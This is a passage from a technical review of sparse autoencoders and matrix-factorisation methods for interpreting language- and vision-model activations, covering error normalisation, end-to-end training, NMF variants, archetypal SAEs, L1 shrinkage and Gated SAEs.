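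### Putting the error on a common scale

If every activation becomes ten times longer, the squared error becomes a hundred times larger, so raw errors are not comparable between layers or networks. The L1 norm of the codes grows only tenfold, so an L1 penalty of fixed weight becomes weaker relative to the error. The usual remedy is to divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. This gives the normalised error, NMSE = 1 − R², where R² is the fraction of variance explained. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses R² as its main measure of reconstruction to avoid this dependence on scale, and reports an R² of 0.9978.

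"Normalised error" can also mean other things, however. Deshpande's training loss divides the squared error by the total squared length of the activations. If the average activation has length 10 and the total variance around it is 1, always predicting the average gives an error of 1/101, or about 1%, compared with 100% on the scale above. Olmo and colleagues divide the length of the error by the length of the activation, with neither squared, so their 0.3 corresponds to 0.09 when squared.

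Dividing by a single overall number doesn't stop activation vectors with very large norms from dominating the loss. In GPT-2 Small, Braun and colleagues found first-token activations with norms of around 3,000. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* addresses this by rescaling each activation vector to unit norm before training.

### The network's loss as a test

A more direct test measures how much the network's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Many papers report this as loss recovered, which uses the loss after setting the activation to zero as its baseline. Zeroing an activation in the network's main pathway does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but the resulting loss was what would be expected from a language model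 trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The raw increase in loss, or its equivalent in compute, is more informative.

### Training on the network's output

Braun and colleagues made this test the training objective. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained SAEs to minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁,

where y is the network's original output distribution, ŷ is its output with the reconstruction in place, and φ is the weight of the L1 penalty. They called this end-to-end training. A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the later layers work as they did before, so a second version adds the squared error of the activations at all later layers. Neither version penalises the error at the layer where the SAE sits.

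For layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, whose own loss is 3.139, they compared three SAEs that raise the loss by similar amounts:

| Trained on (plus an L1 penalty) | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs need at most about half as many active latents, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The SAE trained on KL divergence alone also seems to change how the later layers compute the output. For tokens after the first, its reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the original activations, which does little damage because the network rescales activations before using them. Its errors at later layers were much larger, and runs with different random seeds produced quite different features. If many different dictionaries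 preserve the output equally well, doing so isn't enough to identify the network's own features. Adding the later layers to the loss made the features stable across seeds and brought the errors in the last layers close to those of the ordinary SAE.

Later work got the same improvement in loss with less compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained TopK SAEs on squared error and added a KL divergence term for only the last 25 million of 500 million tokens, rescaling it in every batch to contribute as much as the squared error. On Gemma-2-2B, this did at least as well as end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but worse with 20. Such fine-tuning typically removed 20–50% of the increase in loss that the reconstruction causes. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half of this benefit. Much of the harm that squared-error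 training does to the output therefore seems to come from a simple, correctable error rather than from missing features.

### Whitening the activations

Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance. Let the covariance matrix be EΛEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal directions and the diagonal of Λ contains their variances. The whitened activation is (x − x̄)EΛ^(−1/2). Squared error in this space would divide the squared error along each principal direction by that direction's variance, so omitting a low-variance direction from the reconstruction would increase the error as much as omitting a high-variance one.

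Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, do something milder. Their SAEs encode and decode whitened activations, but they transform each reconstruction back before computing the error, which therefore keeps its usual weights. Whitening still changes the course of the optimisation and the sparsity term. TopK, for instance, now compares latents in units where faint directions are no longer small. They tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with the SAEBench suite:

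| Average score | ReLU with L1 | Whitened | TopK | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The gain in probing is the most convincing result because it is about the same for both designs. The 372% improvement that Sarawatula and Klindt report for targeted probe perturbation is relative to a baseline near zero, and whitened ReLU SAEs still score below TopK SAEs without whitening. For TopK, the changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The ReLU comparison is also harder to interpret because the same L1 weight can lead to a different L0 when the scale of the latents changes. Sarawatula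 and Klindt suggest that the worse reconstructions may come from using capacity on directions that contain only noise. They did not test written explanations.

### Errors weighted by gradients

If g is the gradient of the network's loss with respect to an activation, a small error δ changes the loss by about g · δ. This suggests giving more weight to directions with large gradients. Hänni and colleagues describe an early version of this idea by Graziani and colleagues, who ranked the singular directions of the activations by singular value times average gradient. A direction that raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others could rank low, because its gradients would cancel in the average.

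In the tests by Olmo and colleagues, |g · δ| generally predicted the change in loss better than the length of δ did, especially for small perturbations and later layers. They found that putting gradients into the SAE's loss tends to be unstable and expensive, so they put them into the choice of active latents instead. Their SAE keeps the k latents with the largest values of

zⱼ(1 + β|dⱼ · g|),

where dⱼ is the atom of latent j. Suppose two latents have values 1 and 0.5, and β|dⱼ · g| is 0.1 for the first and 2 for the second. Their scores are 1.1 and 1.5, so the second latent takes precedence although it is weaker. The training loss is still the squared error.

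On layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs and increased the network's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of latents were dead, against 43% for TopK. Other methods reduce dead latents with an auxiliary loss. When Olmo and colleagues steered with single atoms, the probability of the words that each atom points towards rose on average by more than five times as much as with TopK atoms. The strongest atoms were about equally effective in both designs, but the gradient-based SAEs had fewer atoms with no effect. Olmo and colleagues report no loss of interpretability. A drawback is that g depends on the actual next token, so a token's code depends on text that the network has not yet seen.

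### Are features that preserve the output more interpretable?

The evidence that end-to-end SAEs, trained on the network's output and later layers, learn more interpretable latents is mixed at best, though one might expect features that the network uses to make more sense than accidents of the data. Braun and colleagues had a language model explain about 200 latents from each SAE and predict their values. At similar L0, end-to-end SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones (the difference at layer 6 was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.05). At a similar increase in loss, they scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. But they had about half as many active latents in that comparison, which could explain the advantage. Both the explanations and the tests used only the strongest activations.

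Karvonen's results are less favourable. Short fine-tuning on the output improved probing and RAVEL for ReLU SAEs but worsened spurious correlation removal. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent, with gains on spurious correlation removal and losses on RAVEL. SAEs trained end to end throughout had a similar effect on the network's loss to those trained on squared error, but did notably worse on several tests, including RAVEL and feature absorption. Karvonen suspects that training on text in its original order contributed to the worse results, because each batch then contains related tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, since the squared-error SAEs in this comparison were trained on the data in the same order. Whitening, by contrast, improved probing scores but preserved the output less well.

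There is also a case against using the output to decide which features count. The component that Braun and colleagues found before layer 10 hardly affects the next token, but it is still present in the activations. An SAE that drops it describes the predictions more cleanly but the activations less completely. Training on the output doesn't solve the problem of rare concepts either, because the KL divergence is averaged over ordinary text. If losing a concept causes a divergence of 5 on one token in a million, it adds only 0.000005 to the loss. A researcher looking for information that the network rarely acts on therefore has reason to prefer squared error.

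Karvonen raises the opposite possibility, that end-to-end features are closer to the network's real computations and score badly because those computations are tangled. This could be true, but the instability across seeds counts against it for SAEs trained on KL divergence alone. Olmo and colleagues also cite Lee and Heimersheim's hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs succeed partly by producing activations unlike any the network normally has, which would count against it too.

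## Non-negative, clustered and convex factorisations

Constraining the codes Z and atoms D, while keeping the squared error, also influences which directions are found. Fel and colleagues show that K-means, PCA and NMF all minimise ‖X − ZD‖² under different constraints. K-means allows only one active latent per code, with the value 1. PCA requires the atoms to be perpendicular, and NMF requires Z and D to be non-negative.

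### What each constraint allows

K-means reconstructs each activation as a single atom. Each atom is the average of a cluster of similar activations, because the average minimises the total squared distance to the cluster. This makes atoms easy to inspect, but they cannot be combined. If images can show any of ten animals with any of ten pieces of furniture, K-means needs 100 atoms to represent every pair, while a method that adds atoms together needs 20.

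NMF can add atoms but never subtract them. PCA may reconstruct an activation by adding too much of one component and removing the excess with another, but NMF cannot, which favours atoms that represent parts. Non-negativity also rules out the rotated dictionary in the introduction's example, because one of its atoms has a negative coordinate.

NMF does not always determine a unique dictionary. If every activation lies between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), then the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit all the data exactly, and so do the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2). For example, (4, 5) equals 4(1, 0) + 5(0, 1) and also 1(2, 1) + 2(1, 2). The ambiguity disappears if some activations contain only the first concept, (1, 0), and others only the second, (0, 1), because then only atoms along those two directions can reconstruct all the activations.

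NMF turns into a form of clustering if the columns of Z must also be perpendicular. The product of two columns is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can only be zero if no activation uses both atoms. (Fel and colleagues place this condition on the dictionary instead, which would group neurons rather than activations.)

In the previous section's comparison, NMF came between PCA and K-means on both fit and stability. Fel and colleagues also measured how sparse the codes were, using the last layer of three image classifiers and 16,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. K-means left 95% of latents at zero (one active out of 20). NMF codes were only moderately sparse, with 44% of latents at zero on ResNet-50 (about 11 active out of 20) and 64–68% on the other two networks. PCA's reconstructions were further from the nearest real activation, at 0.36 on ResNet-50 against 0.29 for NMF and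 K-means. One likely reason is that PCA can produce negative values, which a layer ending in a ReLU never does.

NMF looks like a sensible compromise on these measures, but there is less evidence about whether it helps people. Fel (2024) turned to concepts in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability: Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, because heat maps of where a classifier looks had been of little use to real users in complex cases. This is a reason to want concepts, but it doesn't show that NMF finds better ones than K-means or PCA. The 2023 comparison includes no user study of its own, but it cites earlier studies of two methods based on NMF and shows example images for the class "rabbit".

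It does illustrate how someone might use the features. In the last layer, the score for a class is a linear function of the activation, so atom j adds exactly zⱼ(dⱼ · w) to the score of the reconstruction, where w is the vector of class weights. Peel texture was the largest contributor for 90% of the images that the network classified as lemons. When the largest contributor was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. Peel texture also explained why the network had mistaken an orange for a lemon.

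### The multiplicative update

NMF has no closed-form solution like PCA's, so the usual algorithm alternates between improving Z and improving D. The gradient of the squared error with respect to Z is 2(ZDDᵀ − XDᵀ). An ordinary gradient step could push a latent below zero. The multiplicative update of Lee and Seung avoids this by giving each latent its own step size, Zᵢⱼ / 2(ZDDᵀ)ᵢⱼ. The old value then cancels, which leaves

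Zᵢⱼ ← Zᵢⱼ · (XDᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (ZDDᵀ)ᵢⱼ.

The numerator is the overlap of atom j with the activation, and the denominator is its overlap with the current reconstruction. A latent grows if the numerator is larger. The dictionary update has the same form, Dⱼₖ ← Dⱼₖ · (ZᵀX)ⱼₖ / (ZᵀZD)ⱼₖ.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the activation is (3, 1), so the correct code is (2, 1). Starting from the code (1, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 1). The atoms' dot products with the activation are 3 and 4, and their dot products with the reconstruction are 2 and 3. The update multiplies each latent by the ratio of the two, giving 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/3 = 1.33, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.14. The second latent overshoots its correct value of 1, but later updates bring it back down.

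Neither update can increase the error, but the algorithm may end at a solution that isn't the best. A latent that reaches exactly zero stays there, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

NMF needs non-negative activations. If some are negative, the numerator in the multiplicative update can be negative, which would make the latent negative too. A different algorithm would not help, because a sum of non-negative atoms with non-negative weights never has a negative coordinate. For example, the squared error on the activation (3, −1) is always at least 1. NMF therefore suits layers that end in a ReLU, but most activations in a language model take both signs.

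Semi-NMF removes this limit by letting the atoms have any sign while keeping the latents non-negative. Finding D for a given Z is then an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX. For Z, one splits each matrix M into its positive part [M]₊ and the size of its negative part [M]₋. The update is

Z ← Z ⊙ √( ([XDᵀ]₊ + Z[DDᵀ]₋) / ([XDᵀ]₋ + Z[DDᵀ]₊) ),

where ⊙, the division and the square root apply to each entry separately. Both halves of the fraction are non-negative whatever the signs in X, so no latent can become negative. A positive latent stops changing when the two halves are equal, which is exactly when its gradient is zero.

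The drawback of semi-NMF is that its atoms can cancel each other, unlike those in NMF. Equal amounts of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) sum to zero, so the argument that non-negativity produces parts-based features is weaker for semi-NMF.

### Semi-NMF on language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, applied the method to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. The MLP is the part of each layer in which every neuron adds a fixed direction, scaled by the neuron's value, to the network's main pathway. An atom here is a combination of neurons, so multiplying it by the MLP's output weights gives its effect on the main pathway.

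The objective is squared error with no penalty on the codes. During training, the algorithm keeps the 1% of entries in each atom with the largest absolute values (5% for GPT-2, which is smaller) and sets the others to zero. This makes the dictionary sparse, so each atom uses few neurons, but a token can use any number of atoms.

Shafran and colleagues trained on 200 sentences written by a language model, ten for each of 20 concepts. They first checked whether each feature's atom was closer to activations from new sentences about its concept than to those from neutral sentences. More than 75% of features passed, but this is a weak test, since a cosine similarity of 0.11 for the concept sentences and 0.10 for the neutral ones would be enough. The scores were comparable to or better than those of public SAEs, and better than those of SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same sentences.

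In the more demanding steering test, Shafran and colleagues amplified or suppressed a feature while Llama or Gemma continued the words "I think that", using seven strengths in each direction. A language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The researchers took the harmonic mean of the two ratings and kept each feature's best result. Semi-NMF, with 100 features, did better than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation over 72 neutral sentences from the average over 72 sentences about the concept.

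Part of the advantage over SAEs may come from the data. The semi-NMF features came from sentences written to express concepts that people can name, while the public SAEs learned from general text and may include many features that are hard to describe or steer with. Comparing semi-NMF with SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences doesn't fully settle this, because SAE training was unstable with so little data and many latents died on Gemma. Shafran and colleagues think better tuning could improve these SAEs.

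They found that features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and that each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. When they decomposed the atoms themselves into fewer atoms, features for single days merged into features for groups of days. They suggest that when a larger SAE splits a general feature into specific ones, the cause may be partly how the network builds specific concepts, and not only how SAEs learn.

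### Agreement between training runs

If two runs of the same method produce different dictionaries, it is hard to say which one describes the network. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this on vision models by training four times with different random seeds. They matched the atoms of two runs one-to-one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs, as the MCC does with atoms and known directions. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. They interpret this as roughly half of the concepts surviving a rerun, but the same average could arise if every concept reappeared as an only moderately similar atom.

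Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. Every atom must be a weighted average of real activations,

D = WX, with W ≥ 0 and every row of W summing to 1.

The atoms then lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every activation. The DINOv2 data contain more than 250 million activations, so W would be far too large. Fel and colleagues therefore replace X with 32,000 K-means centres C. They also let each atom lie slightly outside the hull by setting D = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has length at most δ. The constraint applies only to the dictionary, so they could keep TopK for the codes.

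| DINOv2, 2,000 atoms | Explained variance | Agreement between runs | Distance of atoms from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The archetypal SAE is the only method here that combines a good fit with high agreement between runs, but the hull constraint may not be the reason. Semi-NMF runs agree just as well, even though its atoms are unconstrained. Fel and colleagues also standardise the activations, which normally moves their mean to the origin. The hull then surrounds the origin and contains a short vector in every direction in which the data vary, so the constraint limits the length of atoms but excludes none of these directions. Larger latents can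 make up for short atoms.

The published pseudocode initialises each atom at one of the K-means centres. If all runs use the same centres in the same order, they start from the same dictionary, which could also raise their agreement. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres would show how much of the gain comes from the shared initialisation.

A method that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would get a perfect agreement score of 1, so Fel and colleagues also checked whether the dictionaries were correct, using two tests with known answers. In the first, they measured how similar each class direction in the classifier's last layer was to its closest atom. With 32,000 atoms on the vision model ConvNeXt, the average similarity was 0.56 for the most relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for TopK. With 512 atoms, however, the same version of the archetypal SAE scored 0.12,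 below TopK's 0.17.

The second test measured how accurately the best single latent could detect each object in collages of four objects, drawn from a set of 9 to 20, with one atom per object in the set. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94%, against 83% for semi-NMF, 81% for TopK and 77% for K-means. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the weaker methods recovered less than their scores suggest. The archetypal result is strong, although a researcher working with a real network wouldn't know the right number of atoms.

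### Regions instead of directions

The methods so far use one set of atoms for all activations. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space into regions and describe the variation inside each region separately. They use a mixture of factor analysers, which models an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + tLₖ + noise.

μₖ is the centre of the region, the rows of Lₖ are ten directions of local variation, and t contains the activation's coordinates along them. Each region is a Gaussian with covariance Cₖ = LₖᵀLₖ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variance of each coordinate. Training maximises the probability of the activations under the mixture.

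Within one region, this means minimising

½(x − μₖ)Cₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ)ᵀ + ½ ln det Cₖ.

The first term is a squared error that depends on direction. For a deviation of length 3, it equals 0.5 along a direction with variance 9 and 4.5 along one with variance 1. The second term stops the model from inflating the variances just to shrink the first term. If all regions were equally likely and had the same very small, spherical covariance, the model would assign each activation to its nearest centre, as K-means does. K-means also provides the starting centres.

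The rows of Lₖ have no fixed meaning, because rotating them leaves LₖᵀLₖ unchanged, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the whole ten-dimensional subspace as a unit. They trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One narrow region covered the word "National", with local directions for sports leagues and for committees. Broader themes often spanned several neighbouring regions. Emotions, for example, had separate regions for happiness and surprise.

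Mixtures and public SAEs can be compared on interpretability by adding up the lengths of the parts that make up each reconstruction and calculating the share that belongs to parts with a clear meaning. In one comparison, this share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs. The gap is probably exaggerated because the criteria differed. For local variation in the mixtures, annotators judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared something that distant members lacked. For SAEs, a language model judged whether a stored description of each latent fitted the text. A mixture also has only two parts to interpret, the centre and the local offset.

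The tests that intervene on the network are more informative. On RAVEL, which tests editing a city's attributes, the mixtures scored 4 to 14 points higher than SAEs. On the continent attribute, they slightly beat DAS, a supervised method that searches for the best subspace. On multiple-choice questions, where the task is to change which answer position the network selects, the mixtures scored 80% against 92% for DAS on Gemma, and 71% against 92% on Llama.

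On Gemma, removing the local directions hardly affected the RAVEL scores but cut the multiple-choice score from 80% to 39%. This suggests that attributes such as a city's country depend mainly on the region, while the answer position depends on variation within it. The comparison with SAEs is weakened because Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's training data but took the SAE scores from published results. Makelov and colleagues found that training on text from the task can improve an SAE considerably.

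In steering, the mixtures roughly doubled the median SAE score on Gemma and improved it by about a third on Llama, apart from one layer. The interventions again differed, because the experimenters added a multiple of an atom to the activation for SAEs but moved the activation part of the way to a region's centre for mixtures, which also removes some of the original activation. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

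### Dictionary size, cost and the choice of data

Most of these methods have used much smaller dictionaries than SAEs. Fel and colleagues' 2023 comparison covers one image class at a time, and Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 semi-NMF features. One way to get a larger dictionary is to combine many small ones. At 20 atoms per class, the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give 20,000 atoms, although concepts such as grass would be repeated across classes. The mixtures are larger still, with 352,000 vectors from 32,000 regions that each have a centre and ten local directions.

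The dictionaries are small partly because of memory limits. An algorithm that stores every code, as the multiplicative update does, would need 960 billion entries for 250 million activations and 3,840 atoms, whereas an SAE can discard each batch after using it. Gradient descent on batches makes semi-NMF feasible at this scale. Fel and colleagues trained it that way for the table above, but it explained 67% of the variance, compared with about 90% for the best SAEs. The archetypal constraint also increases memory use. With 3,840 atoms in 768 dimensions, W contains 123 million weights, while an ordinary dictionary has 2.9 million.

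The data sample matters more when the dictionary is small. Semi-NMF can't find a concept that is missing from its 200 sentences. This limit is acceptable for a narrow question, such as how a network represents weekdays, but not for a general search for unexpected concepts. Archetypal SAEs train on far more data, but each of their 32,000 centres represents about 7,800 activations on average, so a concept that occurs in only a few dozen patches could be lost. The departure that δ allows might recover it, but a larger δ weakens the constraint.

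## The L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes

Non-negativity produces some zeros, but more than half of the latents in the NMF codes for ResNet-50 were still active. An L1 penalty makes codes sparser by adding a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values. It also makes the latents that stay active too small, and several later designs are meant to produce zeros without this side effect.

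### Soft thresholding

Suppose an activation contains a single concept at strength a, along an atom of length 1. The objective for its latent z is

(a − z)² + λ|z|.

For positive z, the derivative is −2(a − z) + λ, which equals zero at z = a − λ/2. This solution is positive only if a is above λ/2. If a is between −λ/2 and λ/2, the minimum is at z = 0. If a is below −λ/2, the minimum is at z = a + λ/2, or at zero if latents cannot be negative. This rule is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.5, a true value of 2 becomes 1.75, and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.

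The zeros are exact because |z| has a corner at zero. Raising z slightly above zero reduces the squared error at a rate of 2a but increases the penalty at a rate of λ. If 2a is smaller than λ, even the smallest positive latent increases the total loss. A squared penalty λz² is flat at zero, so for any positive a, a small enough positive latent reduces the total loss, and the minimum is at a/(1 + λ).

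| True value (λ = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With L1 penalty | 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 9.75 |
| With squared penalty | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 |

The slope of the L1 penalty is the same at every positive value, so each latent that remains active loses the same amount, λ/2. Weak concepts lose the largest share of their strength. Because λ/2 is also the threshold below which latents are set to zero, raising the threshold increases the bias. Removing interference of up to 0.5 requires λ = 1, which also subtracts 0.5 from every latent that remains active.

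O'Neill and colleagues trace this effect to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on the Lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", so statisticians have long known about both effects.

The shrinkage is no longer exactly λ/2 when active atoms overlap. If two active atoms have a cosine similarity of ρ, each of their latents shrinks by λ/(2(1 + ρ)). With λ = 0.5, this is 0.17 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.5 for ρ = −0.5. A latent's shrinkage can therefore vary between inputs, depending on which other latents are active.

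An SAE can compute soft thresholding in a single pass. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) notes that a ReLU with a bias acts as a one-sided version of it. If the atoms are perpendicular, an encoder can compute the best L1 code exactly by taking the dot product of each atom with the activation, subtracting λ/2 and applying a ReLU.

### Longer atoms and smaller latents

The introduction described how an SAE can lower the L1 penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its atoms. The one-latent example shows how much damage this does. If the atom has length ℓ, the concept's contribution to the reconstruction is u = zℓ, and the objective becomes

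(a − u)² + (λ/ℓ)u.

The effective penalty weight is now λ/ℓ. With λ = 0.5 and ℓ = 10, the threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.025, so the value of 0.2 that was set to zero before now contributes 0.175. Longer atoms would remove the sparsity along with the shrinkage.

The usual solution is to fix every atom's length at 1, as Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues did. A variant allows any length up to 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, mention that this variant can help distinguish productive directions from unproductive ones, because training pushes only the productive ones to full length.

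The other repair, which comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), lets atoms have any length but multiplies each latent by the length of its atom in the penalty:

λ Σⱼ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖.

Halving zⱼ and doubling dⱼ now leaves the penalty unchanged. In the example, the penalty is λu whatever the value of ℓ, so the solution is again u = a − λ/2. This version has the same minimum as the one with unit-length atoms but needs no constraint during training. Neither fix reduces shrinkage, because both penalise the size of the contribution.

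### The first SAEs on language models

Both 2023 studies that brought SAEs to real language models used squared error and an L1 penalty. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the small model Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 coordinates, and reported their main interpretability scores for SAEs with 1,024 latents. The encoder and decoder shared one matrix. The scores come from the simulation test described earlier, with each explanation written from five strongly activating excerpts and tested on ten excerpts, half of them random.

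In the early layers, SAE latents had clearly higher average scores than random directions, the original coordinates, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to make the values as far from Gaussian as possible). By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Scores also varied between latents, with the first five in layer 1, in arbitrary order, scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

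Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents for its 512 neurons. One of the authors rated the interpretability of 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 neurons and latents, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a separate test, a language model used an explanation of each neuron or latent to pick out words that the neuron or latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing.

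The ratings left out the 460 of the 4,096 latents that were dead or fired on fewer than one input in a million. Stronger activations fitted the explanations better than weaker ones. For example, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens it fires on. That share is 98% when the latent's activation is above 5 and 25% when it is barely active. An L1 penalty does little to discourage such weak activations if they are above the threshold, since an activation of 0.01 adds only 0.01λ to the loss.

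The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.47. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

These studies are good evidence that sparse dictionaries are easier to interpret than neurons, but neither compared L1 with another sparsity term, so they don't show that L1 is the best way to get such dictionaries.

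### How much real SAEs shrink

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, asked how much of the reconstruction error comes from shrinkage. They divided the squared error by the dimension d, so with a penalty weight of c, the formula above predicts that each active latent shrinks by cd/2. With their values, c = 0.002 and d = 512, this is about 0.5. They also showed that the shrinkage should not depend on how often a concept occurs. If it occurs in a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies both the error and the penalty and cancels out.

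SAEs with 2,048 latents, trained on all six layers of Pythia-70M, produced reconstructions that were on average between 84% and 89% as long as the original activation in the first five layers. In the last layer, the average reconstruction was almost the full length.

A reconstruction can be too short for other reasons, however. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the dictionary has an atom only for the first coordinate. The best reconstruction is (2, 0), which has 89% of the activation's length without any shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring

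γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x],

where 1/γ is the factor by which one should multiply all reconstructions to minimise the squared error. For (2, 0), γ is 4/4 = 1. If shrinkage reduces the reconstruction to (1.75, 0), γ falls to 0.875. Wright and Sharkey's length ratios therefore probably overstate shrinkage.

To correct the shrinkage, they froze the encoder, gave every latent its own scaling factor and trained these factors without the sparsity penalty. The same latents stay active, and only the sizes of their activations change. This reduced the squared error by 6% and recovered 16% of the rise in perplexity. Retraining the atoms as well increased these figures to 9% and 24%. When they also let the encoder change, the number of active latents rose sharply. Shrinkage caused some of the error in these SAEs, but most of it came from something else.

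Latents with weak activations needed the largest scaling factors, as the formula predicts (the correlation with log strength was −0.71). Frequent latents also needed larger factors (correlation 0.79), and still did after controlling for strength. The one-latent model cannot explain this relationship with frequency. One possible explanation is that frequent concepts overlap with other active concepts more often, but the study did not test this.

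A scaling factor for each latent cannot completely undo soft thresholding, which shrinks active latents by a constant amount rather than a constant proportion. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a more flexible test that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had introduced. The test keeps the same latents active on each input but finds the values that minimise the squared error. In a toy model with 32 concepts in eight dimensions, this raised the active latents of an L1-trained SAE by 22.5% on average, while those of a TopK SAE changed by only −0.05%. The average change in the latents is cleaner evidence of shrinkage than the drop in squared error, which was 91% for L1 but also 65% for TopK, and so did not come entirely from correcting shrinkage.

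Shrinkage matters less for interpretation than for reconstruction, since most of the tests described earlier are unaffected by it as long as the latent stays positive. It matters more when a researcher compares strengths, for example to rank the concepts in an activation. It also matters for weak concepts, which may fall below the threshold and get no latent.

### Gated SAEs

An ordinary SAE encoder has two jobs: deciding which latents are active and estimating how large they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty is useful only for the first. Their Gated SAE has a separate path for each job. For latent j, it computes

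gate: πⱼ = wⱼ · (x − b) + gⱼ

size: mⱼ = ReLU(sⱼ wⱼ · (x − b) + hⱼ)

and sets zⱼ to mⱼ if πⱼ is positive and to zero otherwise. Both paths read the activation along the same direction wⱼ, but each has its own bias, and the size path has a learned scale sⱼ.

Suppose wⱼ · (x − b) equals the concept's true strength, the gate's bias is −0.25, and the size path has a scale of 1 and a bias of 0. At strength 2, the gate value is 1.75, which is positive, so the latent is 2. At strength 0.2, the gate value is −0.05, so the latent is 0. At strength 0.3, the gate value is only 0.05, but the latent is 0.3. An ordinary SAE with the same threshold would output 1.75, 0 and 0.05. Because both paths use the direction wⱼ, together they are equivalent to a single JumpReLU, which leaves values above its threshold unchanged.

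Training is harder, because the gate is a step function and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂(z)‖² + λ Σⱼ ReLU(πⱼ) + ‖x − x̂*(ReLU(π))‖².

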